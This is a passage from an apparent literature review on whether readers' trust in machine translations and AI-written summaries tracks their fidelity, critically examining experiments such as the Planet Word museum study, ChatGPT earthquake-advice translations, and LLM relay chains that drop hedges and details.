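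The 0.94 correlation probably somewhat overstates how far ordinary readers rely on fluency. The same people scored each text for fluency and believability in one sitting, and someone who has just given a passage a low mark for fluency may well repeat it for believability. The raters were also professional translators who knew Korean, the source language, so they may be better at recognising typical translation errors or guessing the original phrase than readers who know no Korean.

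Martindale and colleagues also classified the passages as believable or unbelievable, and as adequate or inadequate, by whether their scores were above or below average. About 22% of the inadequate passages were believable, from 19% for Farsi to 26% for Arabic. About 83% of the adequate passages were believable, as calculated from the other percentages they report. Treating these two figures as the false-alarm rate and the hit rate gives a d′ of about 1.7, far higher than the roughly 0.4 in the pooled studies of AI advice described earlier.

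The 1.7 describes a panel and doesn't show that a single reader of translations can discriminate that well, because each passage's label rests on the average of several translators, up to ten for Korean. "Adequate" only means better than average for these translations, and the Korean ones were poor overall. The researchers also chose systems that would produce a wide range of quality, including many passages that were fluent but wrong, and a wide range makes correlations stronger. Current language models nearly always write fluent English. If their output hardly varies in fluency, readers lose the cue they relied on most in this study, and the correlation between believability and adequacy should be lower than 0.73.

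### Summaries that readers rate alike

In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) compared readers' ratings of medical research summaries with a test of what the readers had understood. They took 50 scientific abstracts that came with plain-language summaries by human authors, and had GPT-4 write six more summaries of each, with instructions to favour qualities such as simplicity or faithfulness. They recruited 150 people without medical training through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and got 1,346 complete responses.

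Participants first read one summary, without the abstract, and answered three multiple-choice questions about the research's motivation, methods and results. They also rated the summary's simplicity and coherence. The researchers then took the summary away and asked participants to write down what they remembered. Finally, they showed the summary and the abstract together and asked how faithful and informative the summary was, and whether it added useful background.

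Readers' ratings of the GPT-4 and human summaries differed significantly on only one scale, background, where one of the six GPT-4 versions was rated lower. However, readers answered significantly more of the multiple-choice questions correctly after reading the human summaries, although the amount they could recall did not differ significantly. Someone who had only the ratings would conclude that the two kinds of summary worked equally well.

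The comparison may have favored the human summaries. Another language model wrote one set of questions for all versions of a summary, and the description of the method doesn't make clear whether it wrote them from the human version. If it did, the human version was certain to contain the answers. A wrong answer also doesn't show that a summary was unfaithful, since the reader may have misunderstood a correct sentence or the summary may have left the point out.

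In a stricter subset of 459 responses, however, Guo and colleagues found that all five ratings predicted comprehension. The effects were small: a rating one standard deviation higher went with an accuracy score between 0.037 and 0.048 higher, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. Faithfulness, which readers rated with the abstract in front of them, had the largest coefficient. Readers who understood a summary well tended to rate it highly, whoever had written it. This is compatible with the main result because ratings can track comprehension from one reading to the next without separating the human summaries from GPT-4's.

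The researchers also tried ten automated metrics. In their main analysis, they tested the metrics against comprehension scores, not ratings, so this analysis doesn't directly show whether fidelity scores predict readers' opinions. Only QAEval significantly predicted comprehension. It is a question-answering check, so it resembles the test the readers took. ROUGE, BERTScore and the other common metrics had coefficients close to zero.

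Before blaming readers for a weak correlation with a summary metric, one should ask how well the metric measures fidelity in the first place. Lee, Li and Ouyang (2025), in *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries*, compared metrics with human judges who had read the source article and marked the factual errors in each summary. The best metric was a language model, Llama 3.3, that gave each summary a score for faithfulness:

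| Correlation with judges who had the source | News summaries from CNN and the *Daily Mail* | One-sentence summaries (XSum) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, word overlap | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| QAFactEval, question answering | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 as judge | 0.66 | 0.47 |

Even the best metric therefore accounts for only 44% of the variance in the judges' scores on the first set and 22% on the second. If readers could sense fidelity perfectly and their ratings matched the judges', those ratings would still have a correlation of only about 0.2 with ROUGE-L. Studies that use such a metric can't show that readers are insensitive to fidelity. To show that, they need judges who check the source, or summaries with deliberately added errors.

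### Rated quality and trust

The caption studies are also limited because they measured viewers' ratings of quality, usefulness and understanding, but not whether viewers believed what they read. An eight-second delay lowered quality ratings far more than doubling the WER did. This drop more likely reflects annoyance at late captions than a loss of trust in them, though nobody has checked.

Ratings of quality might still work as a rough substitute for trust if the two usually rise and fall together. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, measured both by showing 306 people source texts beside their translations. Some saw a version that a language model had made easy to read, and others saw a version that the researchers had revised to keep more of the source. For simple stories, participants rated the more faithful version higher in quality, and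 their trust in the system's ability to do the task was also higher for that version.

This gives some support for the substitute, with two reservations. First, participants answered all the questions after seeing the same translations, and someone who is pleased with a translation may rate everything about it highly. Second, not every kind of trust followed quality. Participants' willingness to give the system personal information did not differ reliably between the two versions, even for the simple stories.

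The result was less encouraging for complex literary and philosophical prose. The revised version again kept more of the source, and participants again had the source on the screen, but Mao and colleagues found no reliable difference between the versions in rated quality or trust.

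## Experiments with errors in machine translation

Experiments can separate readers' responses to a translation's meaning from their responses to its prose more fully than ratings of existing translations can. If one system's translation of a passage is clumsy but roughly right and another's is smooth but wrong, an experimenter can show each version to a different group of readers. This is harder with captions, because a misheard word usually damages both the sentence and its meaning. Summaries are difficult for another reason, which is that readers can often open the original. Many users of translation can't read the source, so their trust can only come from the output, what they already know, or what happens when they act on it. Bilingual readers are a natural comparison group because they can check the translation against the source.

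### The 2018 pilot

*Fluency Over Adequacy*, a pilot survey by Martindale and Carpuat (2018), reported that disfluent translations reduced trust more than fluent but wrong ones. Martindale and Carpuat had expected the reverse because, in an earlier face recognition experiment, people who accepted a computer's wrong suggestion and then learned the truth lost more trust than people who had rejected the suggestion. A reader misled by a fluent mistranslation seemed to be in the same position as those who had accepted the suggestion.

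Participants in the United States read five translated news passages. They believed that a single system had produced all five, but the researchers had taken them from entries to the 2016 competition of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Everyone read the same good translations of the first, second, third and fifth passages. For the fourth, a control group read another good translation, a second group read a disfluent one, and a third read a fluent one with the wrong meaning, which Martindale and Carpuat called misleading. After each passage, participants rated their trust in that translation and in the system. They then saw a human translation of the same passage and rated both again.

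Before seeing the human translation, participants also had to choose between two opposite accounts of what the passage had said. For the misleading passage, the "correct" answer was the false one, and the researchers excluded anyone who did not choose it, so everyone left in that group had taken in the wrong meaning. The final sample was 89 people: 32 in the disfluent group, 28 in the misleading group and 29 in the control group.

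Average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the disfluent translation, then recovered as soon as participants read the next good one. Among participants who read the misleading translation, it fell by only 0.21, not significantly different from the change in the control group. Seeing the correct human translation made little difference to their trust in the misleading passage, which averaged 3.00 before and 3.11 afterwards.

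These groups are small, so the estimates are imprecise. If changes in trust varied as much in the control group as in the misleading group, the 95% interval for the misleading translation's effect on trust, compared with another good translation, runs from a loss of about 1.3 points to a gain of about a quarter of a point. The pilot is therefore fairly good evidence that this disfluent passage reduced trust more than this misleading one, but it doesn't show that the misleading one had no effect.

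The experiment also used only one passage of each kind, and the two differed in more than fluency. The disfluent passage also had fairly low adequacy scores, and it was so garbled that half of the participants who had answered every other comprehension question correctly got this one wrong. Some of the lost trust may have been a reaction to a text they couldn't use. At the start, 57% of the misleading group had a positive view of machine translation, against 31% of the disfluent group. Nobody checked whether participants understood the human translation or noticed that it contradicted what they had just read, and a contradiction had no consequences for them.

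Martindale and Carpuat left open whether people care more about fluency than about adequacy or find adequacy harder to judge. If adequacy is harder to judge, errors in fluent translations should reduce trust once readers can't overlook them.

### The museum experiment

Seven years later, in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed a larger experiment so that some readers would make that discovery. The team, which included Martindale and Carpuat, recruited visitors at Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C. After excluding people who had not finished or had done the task with a companion, the researchers had 452 participants, of whom 63 reported no Spanish, 353 some Spanish and 36 high proficiency.

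Visitors had to help a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum to find something she had lost. In each of four trials, they saw a Spanish message describing a place she had been, together with an English translation. They said whether the translation seemed correct, unclear or problematic, chose which of two photographs showed the place, and rated their confidence in the choice from 1 to 5. They then learned whether they had chosen correctly. The first and last translations were correct and the middle two contained errors. Each participant saw only one of three types of error:

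- Fluency errors without impact made the English odd but did not point to the wrong photograph, as in "I touched the white speakers hanging from the aol", where the Spanish has "tree".
- Adequacy errors without impact changed the meaning, but the English still fitted the right photograph better.
- Adequacy errors with impact changed the meaning so that the English fitted the wrong photograph.

One message, "Pisé letras y señales de muchos idiomas" ("I stepped on letters and signs of many languages"), was translated as "Write letters and signs of many languages". The correct photograph showed a floor near a lift with characters from many languages on it. For some participants, the other photograph showed green sticky notes on a wall, with text about a favourite word from another language. Anyone who relied on the English would look for writing and choose the sticky notes. Other participants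 saw the same message, translation and floor photograph, but their second photograph showed a girl looking at a newspaper on a screen. Nothing in it suggested writing letters in many languages, so the floor was still the better match for the English.

Whether the error did harm depended on what the reader had to decide, so the translation counted as an error with impact for the first set of participants and without impact for the second. A fidelity metric would give the translation the same score in both cases because it compares only the texts.

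The results depended heavily on how much Spanish participants knew. In this table, "no" means that Xiao and colleagues found no statistically significant difference:

| | No Spanish | Some Spanish | High proficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated fluency errors below correct translations | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rated adequacy errors below correct translations | No | No | Yes |
| Chose the right photograph less often after adequacy errors with impact | Yes | Yes | No |
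| Felt less confident after errors | No | No | No |

In the statistical model, an adequacy error with impact cut the odds of choosing the right photograph to about a ninth of the odds with a correct translation. At that rate, someone who would otherwise have been right nine times in ten would be right about half the time. People who knew more Spanish were more confident overall, but at no level of Spanish did confidence depend reliably on whether the translation was faulty, so it would not have been a useful sign of errors.

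Museum visitors who knew no Spanish did not rate sentences with fluency errors (first row) reliably lower than correct ones. This is surprising because the 2018 result suggests that any reader of English can spot bad English and will rate the system lower for it. English speakers in a validation study had also noticed these errors without relying on the Spanish.

Small sample size may be part of the explanation. The 63 people with no Spanish were split across three error types, leaving about 21 per type, each of whom saw two faulty translations. A moderate effect could go undetected in a group that size, although the even smaller group with high proficiency did show clear differences. The errors were also milder than the garbled passage in the 2018 survey, often a single wrong word in a short sentence. The visitors also had the Spanish in front of them, whereas the 2018 participants first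 judged the English alone. A person who can't read the original may attribute an odd word to a museum exhibit or a Spanish idiom she doesn't know, and so feel unable to say that the translation is wrong.

Xiao and colleagues treat willingness to use the translator again as a measure of trust, and their results on this measure give the 2018 claim some support. On a scale from 1 to 5, willingness averaged 2.81 after fluency errors, 2.90 after adequacy errors with impact and 3.00 after adequacy errors without impact. The first two averages were significantly lower than the third but did not differ significantly from each other. People were less willing to reuse the translator after visibly odd English, or after an error of meaning that led them to choose the wrong photograph, than after an error of meaning that did neither. This fits the idea that fluent errors reduce trust less mainly because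 readers don't find out about them.

The support is modest, however, because the largest gap is less than a fifth of a point. That is smaller than the standard error reported for each average, about 0.20, although comparisons between groups can be more precise than the separate averages if the averages share some sources of uncertainty. Every participant also saw two faulty translations, so the experiment can't show how willing people would have been to reuse a translator that made no errors.

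### Reliance without belief

Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who were not bilingual often relied on faulty translations because they could not assess them and didn't know what else to do, not because they were confident that the translations were correct. Participants with less Spanish generally rated translations lower and were less confident in their choices, but they still chose the wrong photograph when a translation was misleading. Those who saw adequacy errors with impact were more likely to report comparing the English with the Spanish, apparently to check the translation, but this did not prevent mistakes by participants without good Spanish.

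This evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not ask participants why they chose a photograph. They offered three descriptions of how people might have judged the translations: by intuition or no strategy, by comparing the two texts, or by using their knowledge of Spanish. The middle language group, "some Spanish", also made up 78% of the sample and could presumably include anyone from people who knew a few words to people who had taken years of lessons, so "not bilingual" describes people with very different levels of Spanish.

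The design of the task supports the conclusion in another way, because even a sceptic would have had reason to follow the English. Participants had to choose one of two photographs and could not skip a trial or ask for another translation. Suppose a visitor thinks the translation has a probability *p* of being right about the detail that distinguishes the photographs, and that a wrong translation gives no clue either way. If she follows the English, her chance of choosing correctly is

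$$p + \frac{1-p}{2} = \frac{1+p}{2}$$

This is better than guessing for any *p* above zero. Even if she thinks the translation has only a one-in-five chance of being right, following it gives her a 60% chance of success, compared with 50% if she tosses a coin. If she instead expects every wrong translation to point to the wrong photograph, she should follow the translation only when *p* is above one half. In either case, her choice does not show that she is confident enough in the translation's accuracy to rely on it when signing a contract or taking a medicine.

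Reliance is weak evidence of trust when the recipient has no good alternative. Players in Han and colleagues' speech-translation game could pay for a professional version instead, but museum visitors had no such option. The visitors over-relied on unfaithful messages by acting on them, but this doesn't show that they trusted those messages too much.

A warning might help someone who wrongly believes that translations are reliable, but it would do little for a museum visitor who already doubts them and can't read Spanish. She would need a way to check the message or another source of information. In many everyday situations neither is available and people have to act anyway, as when a tourist orders from a translated menu.

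### Real errors in earthquake instructions

In *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging*, Ayvazyan, Hao and Pym (2026) used a text with much higher stakes than a museum game, the Victorian government's advice on surviving an earthquake. In October 2024 they had ChatGPT-4o translate it from English into Chinese and Spanish. They then shortened the text to about half its length, keeping the passages that looked wrong or ambiguous. The participants were translation students at universities in Melbourne and Tarragona, 62 of them native speakers of Chinese and 55 with native-level Spanish. They read the shortened version without the English and answered questions about what to do.

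The English warning was not to use a doorway unless you knew it was load-bearing. The Spanish translation was "No uses una puerta" ("Don't use a door"). Only 44% of the Spanish speakers understood that they should not shelter under a door frame. Most of the others thought it meant not to open a door or not to walk through one. Only about 10% chose "not sure". Two-thirds of the Chinese speakers understood the Chinese version, and none of the rest said they were unsure.

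Readers understood some flawed translations correctly. For "cover", the Chinese translation used a verb that usually refers to covering fire in battle, but 94% of readers worked out that they should find something to shelter under. Context can help readers interpret a strange word when the sensible meaning is obvious, but it helps less with "Don't use a door", which makes sense as it stands.

The experiment also gives some evidence about the students' attitudes to ChatGPT. After receiving the English, they revised the translations themselves and then compared their work with ChatGPT's revisions. Only 13% of the Spanish group had corrected the word for "door", which ChatGPT corrected to "door frame". Of the students who had left the error in place, 46% said they should have thought of the change, but 30% called it unjustified. In the Chinese version, ChatGPT changed the doorway warning to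 a phrase that could still mean "don't stand at the door", yet 44% of the Chinese group judged this better than their own version. Ayvazyan and colleagues see too little trust in the Spanish group's response and too much in the Chinese group's, where they suspect that natural phrasing hid a vague instruction.

These judgements of rival revisions came from trainee translators who could read both languages, so they are quite different from a resident's trust in an emergency message. The experiment also had no group that read a faithful translation from the start, so it can't measure discrimination. It does show that real output from a widely used system can read well enough to mislead people about a physical danger, at least when a text contains more such errors than usual.

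In a smaller study, 20 translation students corrected ChatGPT's Spanish version of a German text about inflation and made similar mistakes in both directions. Iulia Mihalache and María-José Varela Salinas report in the European Association for Machine Translation's *Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference* (2026) that the students tended to accept fluent sentences with subtle distortions of meaning. The students also altered sentences that were already acceptable, and errors they had introduced themselves made up 21% of the 132 instances that the researchers classified.

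In both studies, people missed errors even with the source text in front of them. Readers in the experiment by Mao and colleagues could also see both texts. They trusted the more faithful translations more for simple stories (7.43 out of 10, against 6.70) but not for complex prose, even though fidelity, as measured by the learned translation metric COMET, rose more for the prose (by 0.083) than for the stories (by 0.045). The researchers tested the more and less faithful translations in separate periods, so changes in the public's view of AI could have affected the comparison.

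### Constructed errors and current systems

The relevance of these experiments to present-day translation depends partly on whether their errors resemble those current systems make. Xiao and colleagues could not find enough natural errors that were short, easy to picture and related to the museum, so they generated translations with several language models, including the small Llama-3 8B, and sometimes damaged the Spanish input to cause mistakes.

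Some of the results look dated, because a current system is unlikely to write that speakers hang "from the aol" or that a library has "children's bros". Those sentences also don't isolate the effect of fluency, because "bros" hides the meaning "books" as well as making the English worse. Other items are much more realistic. The Spanish word "historia" can mean "story" or "history", and one translation had "I saw history come to life" where the speaker meant a story. The English is perfect, and a reader can't tell from it that the word had another meaning. ChatGPT's "door" for "doorway" is the same kind of error, and the researchers did not introduce it.

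In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026), 13 professional translators marked errors in translations from English into Russian by seven leading systems from 2024 and one human translator. On average, each passage had 1.56 errors of meaning and 3.00 errors of form, such as poor grammar or style. The errors of meaning were more serious, averaging 3.89 on a five-point severity scale, against 2.74 for errors of form. The best two systems scored higher than the human translator for accuracy, but the human scored highest for fluency.

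Experts could therefore see that these systems' prose was flawed, but ordinary readers might not notice. The professionals spent a median of more than six minutes on each passage and found 4.66 errors per passage. Annotators for the original competition, who also had the source, spent 34 seconds and found 0.65. If hurried bilingual annotators missed most of the errors, someone who reads only the translation would probably miss them too.

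The mix of errors also varies by language and counting method. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* found about twice as many errors of form as of meaning, but *LQM* (2026) found more errors of meaning than of form in six language models' translations between English and seven Arabic dialects. Mistranslations made up 60% of the errors in that study, compared with 5% for grammar and 2% for spelling. The 60% probably includes some other kinds of error, because annotators used "mistranslation" as a catch-all label. Even so, the low figure for spelling suggests that slips like "aol" are a small share of the errors readers now encounter.

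*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human translations were in the top-ranked group for only six of 15 language pairs. The organisers had deliberately chosen difficult texts, and leading systems still had trouble with non-standard writing, specialist terms and grammatical gender in some languages. Transcribed speech was the hardest material, probably because the speech recogniser had already made mistakes. These weaknesses are closer to the adequacy errors in the museum than to the fluency errors, because a wrong technical term or a "he" for a "she" can appear in an otherwise fluent sentence.

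Machine translation improves so quickly that experiments on its errors can become outdated. When Ayvazyan and colleagues repeated their request to ChatGPT in April 2025, six months after the first translation, it changed "door" to "frame of a door" without special instructions, but the problem with "drop to the ground" remained.

Errors were also far more frequent in the experiments than they usually are in practice. Half of the translations in the museum were wrong, while Martindale and Carpuat counted 434 misleading segments among the 43,911 submitted to the 2016 competition, or about 1%. Someone who encounters one misleading sentence in a hundred, and doesn't learn it was wrong, has little reason to change their opinion of the translator. Museum visitors encountered two faulty translations in a few minutes, with feedback after each, and their willingness to reuse the tool still differed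 by less than a fifth of a point between types of error.

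## Experiments with summaries that lose or distort information

A loss of fidelity is harder to notice in a summary than in a translation, because a summary has to leave out most of the text. A reader may spot a mistranslated word because it looks odd, but nothing in a summary shows that a caveat is missing. Many people also read a summary to avoid reading the original, so they are unlikely to compare the two. Researchers have measured how much language models omit or change when they summarise and how far people trust the summaries, but they have seldom measured both with the same texts.

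### One hundred relays

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, adapted the game of telephone, in which players whisper a message along a line and compare the end with the beginning. They gave a text to a language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. They then gave a fresh copy of the model only that output and the same instruction, and repeated this for 100 relays. Finally, they told the model to share the information with a human reader. Because the model's wording varies from run to run, they sent each text through 100 separate chains.

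The first text was an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. The researchers tracked 26 details, including names, dates, percentages, quotations and hedges. By the hundredth relay, an average of 8.8 details remained and the text had shrunk to about 50 words. The final instruction to write for a human restored almost none of the lost details.

Some kinds of detail lasted much longer than others. The name of the city survived in every chain, and the cost usually did. About half of the hedges, such as a warning that the budget was "likely to increase", were lost after one relay, and about half of the quotations and percentages were lost after one to three. This ranking is rough because some categories contained only one or two details.

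The researchers also computed the semantic similarity between each relayed text and the original. They based the score on the angle between the two texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Embeddings that point in the same direction score 1. At the end of the chains, the score was still about 0.78, although two-thirds of the details were gone.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose an embedding had one entry for each of the 26 details, equal to 1 if the text contains the detail and 0 if it doesn't, plus one entry for the topic, equal to √17 in both texts. The squared length of the original's list is then 17 + 26 = 43. For a relayed text with nine details it is 17 + 9 = 26, and the overlap between the two lists is also 26. The similarity is

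$$\frac{26}{\sqrt{43 \times 26}} = \sqrt{\frac{26}{43}} \approx 0.78$$

Real embeddings have no separate entry for each fact, and the 17 was chosen to match the observed score. But the arithmetic shows how a shared topic can keep the similarity high despite a large loss of detail. Even without a topic entry, the similarity would be √(9/26), or 0.59, although only 35% of the details remain. A score of 0.78 is also hard to interpret without knowing how two unrelated news stories would score.

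The loss can also look small at each step. If a model kept 95% of the remaining details each time, anyone who checked a single relay would find it nearly perfect, but only 36% of the details would be left after 20 relays. In the experiment, however, the losses were steepest at the start and had nearly stopped by the twentieth relay.

Ghafouri and Ferrara describe the process as compression without substitution, meaning that the model deletes information and puts nothing in its place. The relayed article that they later showed to readers doesn't quite fit this description. In the original, a councilman who opposed the project cited a 2019 parks project that had gone 40% over budget. The relayed version omits the councilman and says the libraries face "potential budget overruns of up to 40%". It also gives a start date of January 2024, although the original gives no year for the start. Anyone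 who checked only for the figure "40%" would count it as preserved, even though it now refers to a different project.

### What readers learned and what they trusted

Ghafouri and Ferrara then tested how people responded to five kinds of text, with about 200 participants for each kind. Participants read either original texts or versions from the end of a chain.

Readers of the original library article answered 81% of four factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the relayed version. Nearly all of this difference came from two questions whose answers were missing from the relayed version: how many jobs the project would create (2% correct) and who had called the timeline unrealistic (1%). Readers of the relayed version averaged 83% on the other two questions, so their lower overall recall mostly reflects what the model had removed rather than poor memory of what they read.

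The missing answers also show how a summary might create false beliefs. The printed question about the timeline offers three names and no option for "not provided". If participants had guessed at random, about a third would have chosen the right name, the councilman's, but almost nobody did. Most probably chose the mayor, the only person named in the relayed version. They had to choose someone, so this doesn't show that they believed their answer. The question about jobs offered "This information was not provided", which was the right answer for anyone who had read the relayed version, but the researchers counted only "35 jobs" as correct.

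Readers rated the relayed article lower than the original for giving them enough information to form an opinion (2.86 against 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 7). Their support for the libraries did not differ reliably between the two versions.

The researchers measured trust with a different pair of texts, about artificial sweeteners and weight. One was full of hedges and the other was full of certainty. Each participant read either both originals or both relayed versions, then rated statements from 1 to 7:

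| Statement | Hedged, original | Hedged, relayed | Assertive, original | Assertive, relayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author is credible | 3.78 | 4.42 | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| I trust the information | 3.56 | 4.30 | 3.19 | 4.36 |
| The author's confidence is appropriate | 3.72 | 4.74 | 3.65 | 4.41 |
| I would consider using sweeteners | 2.93 | 2.53 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| I would share this information | 3.19 | 4.20 | 3.10 | 3.65 |

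Trust, credibility and willingness to share all rose after the relays, for both sweetener texts. Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that relayed text seems more authoritative even as readers learn less from it. However, they tested recall only on the library article and trust only on the sweetener texts, so they did not show that the same readers trusted a text more and learned less from it.

The originals were also easy to improve on. The hedged one began, "It is perhaps theoretically possible to view artificial sweeteners as vague alternatives to sugar", and the assertive one called weight loss from sweeteners "an irrefutable fact". The relayed version of the assertive text was one mild sentence about people using sweeteners to cut calories and manage their weight. It was much less faithful to the original but much more reasonable. Participants were arguably right to trust it more, because they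 were asked whether they trusted the information, and a faithful copy would have repeated an absurd claim.

The relayed version of the hedged text is more worrying, because the model turned a vague doubt into a research finding and people trusted it more. The original mentioned only "scattered observations" and the possibility that preferences might shift elsewhere. The relayed version opened with "Recent research suggests" and claimed that people typically make up for the saved calories by eating more later in the day. Average trust rose by 0.74 points, although this is one text and its original was barely readable.

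Willingness to use sweeteners didn't rise for either text. Ghafouri and Ferrara take this as a sign that relayed text sounds more authoritative without being proportionally more persuasive. That may be true for the assertive text, but the relayed version of the hedged text suggested that sweeteners may not work very well for weight loss, so readers who believed it should have become less willing to use them. The small fall from 2.93 to 2.53 (*p* = 0.06) is consistent with readers believing it.

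A fairer test would start from a sensible text. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten sweetener texts for the chains, ranging from very hedged to extreme, and all ten ended up at about the same moderate level of assertiveness. Participants saw only the second most hedged and the second most assertive. If the test had used a moderate text from the middle of the range, the relays would still have removed or changed content, but there would have been little absurdity to remove. Any gain in trust would then be harder to attribute to a more moderate tone.

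Readers rated texts as less fair when the relays had removed much of the argument. One original set out four considerations for and against letting a controversial speaker appear at a university, with reasons for each. The relayed version was two sentences that named a "four-pillar framework" and gave none of the reasons. Agreement that the text presented both sides fairly fell from 6.46 to 4.46, and readers became less confident in their own opinion, although their average support for the speaker hardly changed. For a text about data privacy, agreement that it presented several perspectives fairly fell from 5.90 to 4.85. These participants did not rate trust, so they may have believed the text even if they found it one-sided or thin.

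In the last experiment, the original was a plain post from someone moving to Seattle for a new job. The relayed version included invented neighbourhoods and a requirement to live near a railway line, and it turned the person's last day at the old job into the first day at the new one. Readers found it less genuine than the original (3.72 against 5.25) but were more willing to share it (2.80 against 2.20). They may have found it less genuine without noticing any of the errors, because it also referred to the person as "a user", which is enough to make a personal post feel less genuine.

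### Shorter chains and single summaries

Very few messages pass through 100 language models. In the example that Ghafouri and Ferrara give as realistic, one model condenses a news report, another rewrites it and a third reformats it for a new audience. The half-lives suggest that this short chain would still remove many of the hedges and quotations. But participants saw only the ends of the long chains, so the experiments don't show whether one or three summaries would change anyone's trust.

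A single step changed the emotion of some posts. A language model acting as judge still classified 96% of posts about an anxious person's move as mainly anxious after 100 relays. After one instruction to share the message with a human reader, it classified only 27% as anxious and 55% as hopeful. The intended audience may therefore matter as much as the number of relays, at least for this model.

The choice of model and instruction also limits the result. The researchers used one model and told it to pass on the "important parts", which encourages it to omit the rest. An instruction to keep every hedge and attribution might have produced a very different text.

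Participants also read only one of the 100 relayed versions of each original. On average, fewer than a quarter of the percentages in the library article remained after the relays, but the version shown to participants kept two of the four. One of those two was the answer to a recall question, so readers of a more typical version might have scored lower. A sample of 200 people gives a fairly precise estimate of how readers respond to one text, but little evidence of how they would respond to the other 99.

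### Science summaries that claim too much

Single summaries of real research can change meaning as well. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the abstracts or articles they came from. They looked for conclusions that had become broader in any of three ways:

- A finding about the people in a study becomes a statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective".
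- A result in the past tense moves into the present tense.
- A description turns into a recommendation.

In one original text, a weekly dose of the diabetes drug dulaglutide improved blood sugar control over 26 weeks, compared with a placebo, in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. The summary omitted the dose, the 26 weeks and the placebo, and added safety to the conclusion.

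Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. This table gives the number of summaries of the same abstracts that contained one, first with a simple request for a summary and then with an added instruction not to introduce inaccuracies:

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
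| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model here except Claude. A user who asked for it would probably trust the summary more, although they would have less reason to trust it with most of these models.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared language models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with experts' summaries of the same articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models. An odds ratio can sound more dramatic than the difference in percentages. For example, if 40% of the experts' summaries had broad conclusions, this ratio would mean that 76% of the models' summaries did, which is less than twice as many.

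Some of these changes may not count as a loss of fidelity. Peters and Chin-Yee count each kind of change separately for the four older models. In all eight combinations of model and prompt, the number of summaries that introduced a broad conclusion equals the number that changed past tense to present. Changes of tense may therefore account for much of the headline result. A specialist may read "surgery was associated with fewer cancers" as describing one group of patients and "surgery is associated with fewer cancers" as describing patients in general. Many readers wouldn't notice the difference, and the change is much less serious than omitting the dose and duration of a drug trial.

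The models are also fairly old, with the newest dating from early 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones. This kind of error still matters for trust, because a broader conclusion is usually shorter and easier to read than the original. In Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, Peters says that a generalisation can seem benign or even helpful until the reader realises that it has changed the meaning. For example, a patient who read a smooth, general sentence about dulaglutide would not learn from it that the trial lasted only 26 weeks.

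Peters and Chin-Yee did not test readers, so their results don't show whether anyone trusted these summaries. In a later study, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) compared how lay people, scientists and language models interpret statements such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", which don't specify how many people they apply to. They warn that such statements can lead audiences to overgeneralise, especially when groups interpret them differently. The study concerns what people take a sentence to mean, which they need to work out before they can trust it appropriately.

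### Simpler summaries and trust in scientists

Markowitz (2024), in *From complexity to clarity*, measured readers' trust without measuring fidelity. *PNAS* asks its authors for a short statement of why their research matters, written for people outside their field. Markowitz had GPT-4 write such statements from the abstracts of 800 papers and, using a word-counting program, found that they were generally simpler than the authors' own. He then asked people to rate the scientist who had supposedly written each statement, without telling them that GPT-4 had written some of them.

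| Average rating, 1 to 7 | GPT-4 | *PNAS* authors |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment, 274 people, 5 pairs of texts** | | |
| Trustworthy | 4.70 | 4.42 |
| Credible | 4.72 | 4.47 |
| Intelligent | 5.00 | 5.15 |
| **Second experiment, 250 people, 20 pairs of texts** | | |
| Trustworthy | 4.71 | 4.64 |
| Credible | 4.81 | 4.73 |
| Intelligent | 5.07 | 5.24 |

In the first experiment, readers found the supposed writers of the simpler statements more trustworthy and credible, but less intelligent. The gains were small, and the version people read accounted for about 1.5% of the variance in trustworthiness. In the second experiment, the differences in trustworthiness and credibility were not statistically significant.

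The effect may have shrunk because of the choice of texts. Markowitz picked the pairs that differed most in their use of common words, so the first experiment had the five most extreme pairs. With 20 pairs, the average difference was smaller. For a typical pair, simpler wording might make no detectable difference to trust in the author.

In the second experiment, readers of GPT-4's statements summarized what they had read more accurately, as scored by GPT-4o and by GPT-4 itself, but did not do significantly better on a multiple-choice question. By contrast, when Guo and colleagues tested plain-language medical summaries, people understood the human versions better. Both results may depend on how hard the human texts were. Markowitz deliberately chose pairs in which the scientists' wording was much less common than GPT-4's.

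Better comprehension of a summary doesn't show that the summary is accurate. Markowitz had a language model write multiple-choice questions that could be answered from either version, so they couldn't test anything GPT-4 had dropped or added. Following the journal's own guidance, Markowitz also prompted GPT-4 to avoid numbers and measurements unless they were necessary. This is reasonable for a general audience, but it could remove details that show how far a finding applies.

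If GPT-4's statements were as faithful as the scientists' own, the extra trust in the first experiment was harmless and probably useful. If they overgeneralised, as GPT-4 Turbo's summaries often did in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, readers trusted scientists more for claims the scientists had not made. A specialist could find out which happened by comparing the 20 pairs of statements with their abstracts.

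### Product reviews and purchase intentions

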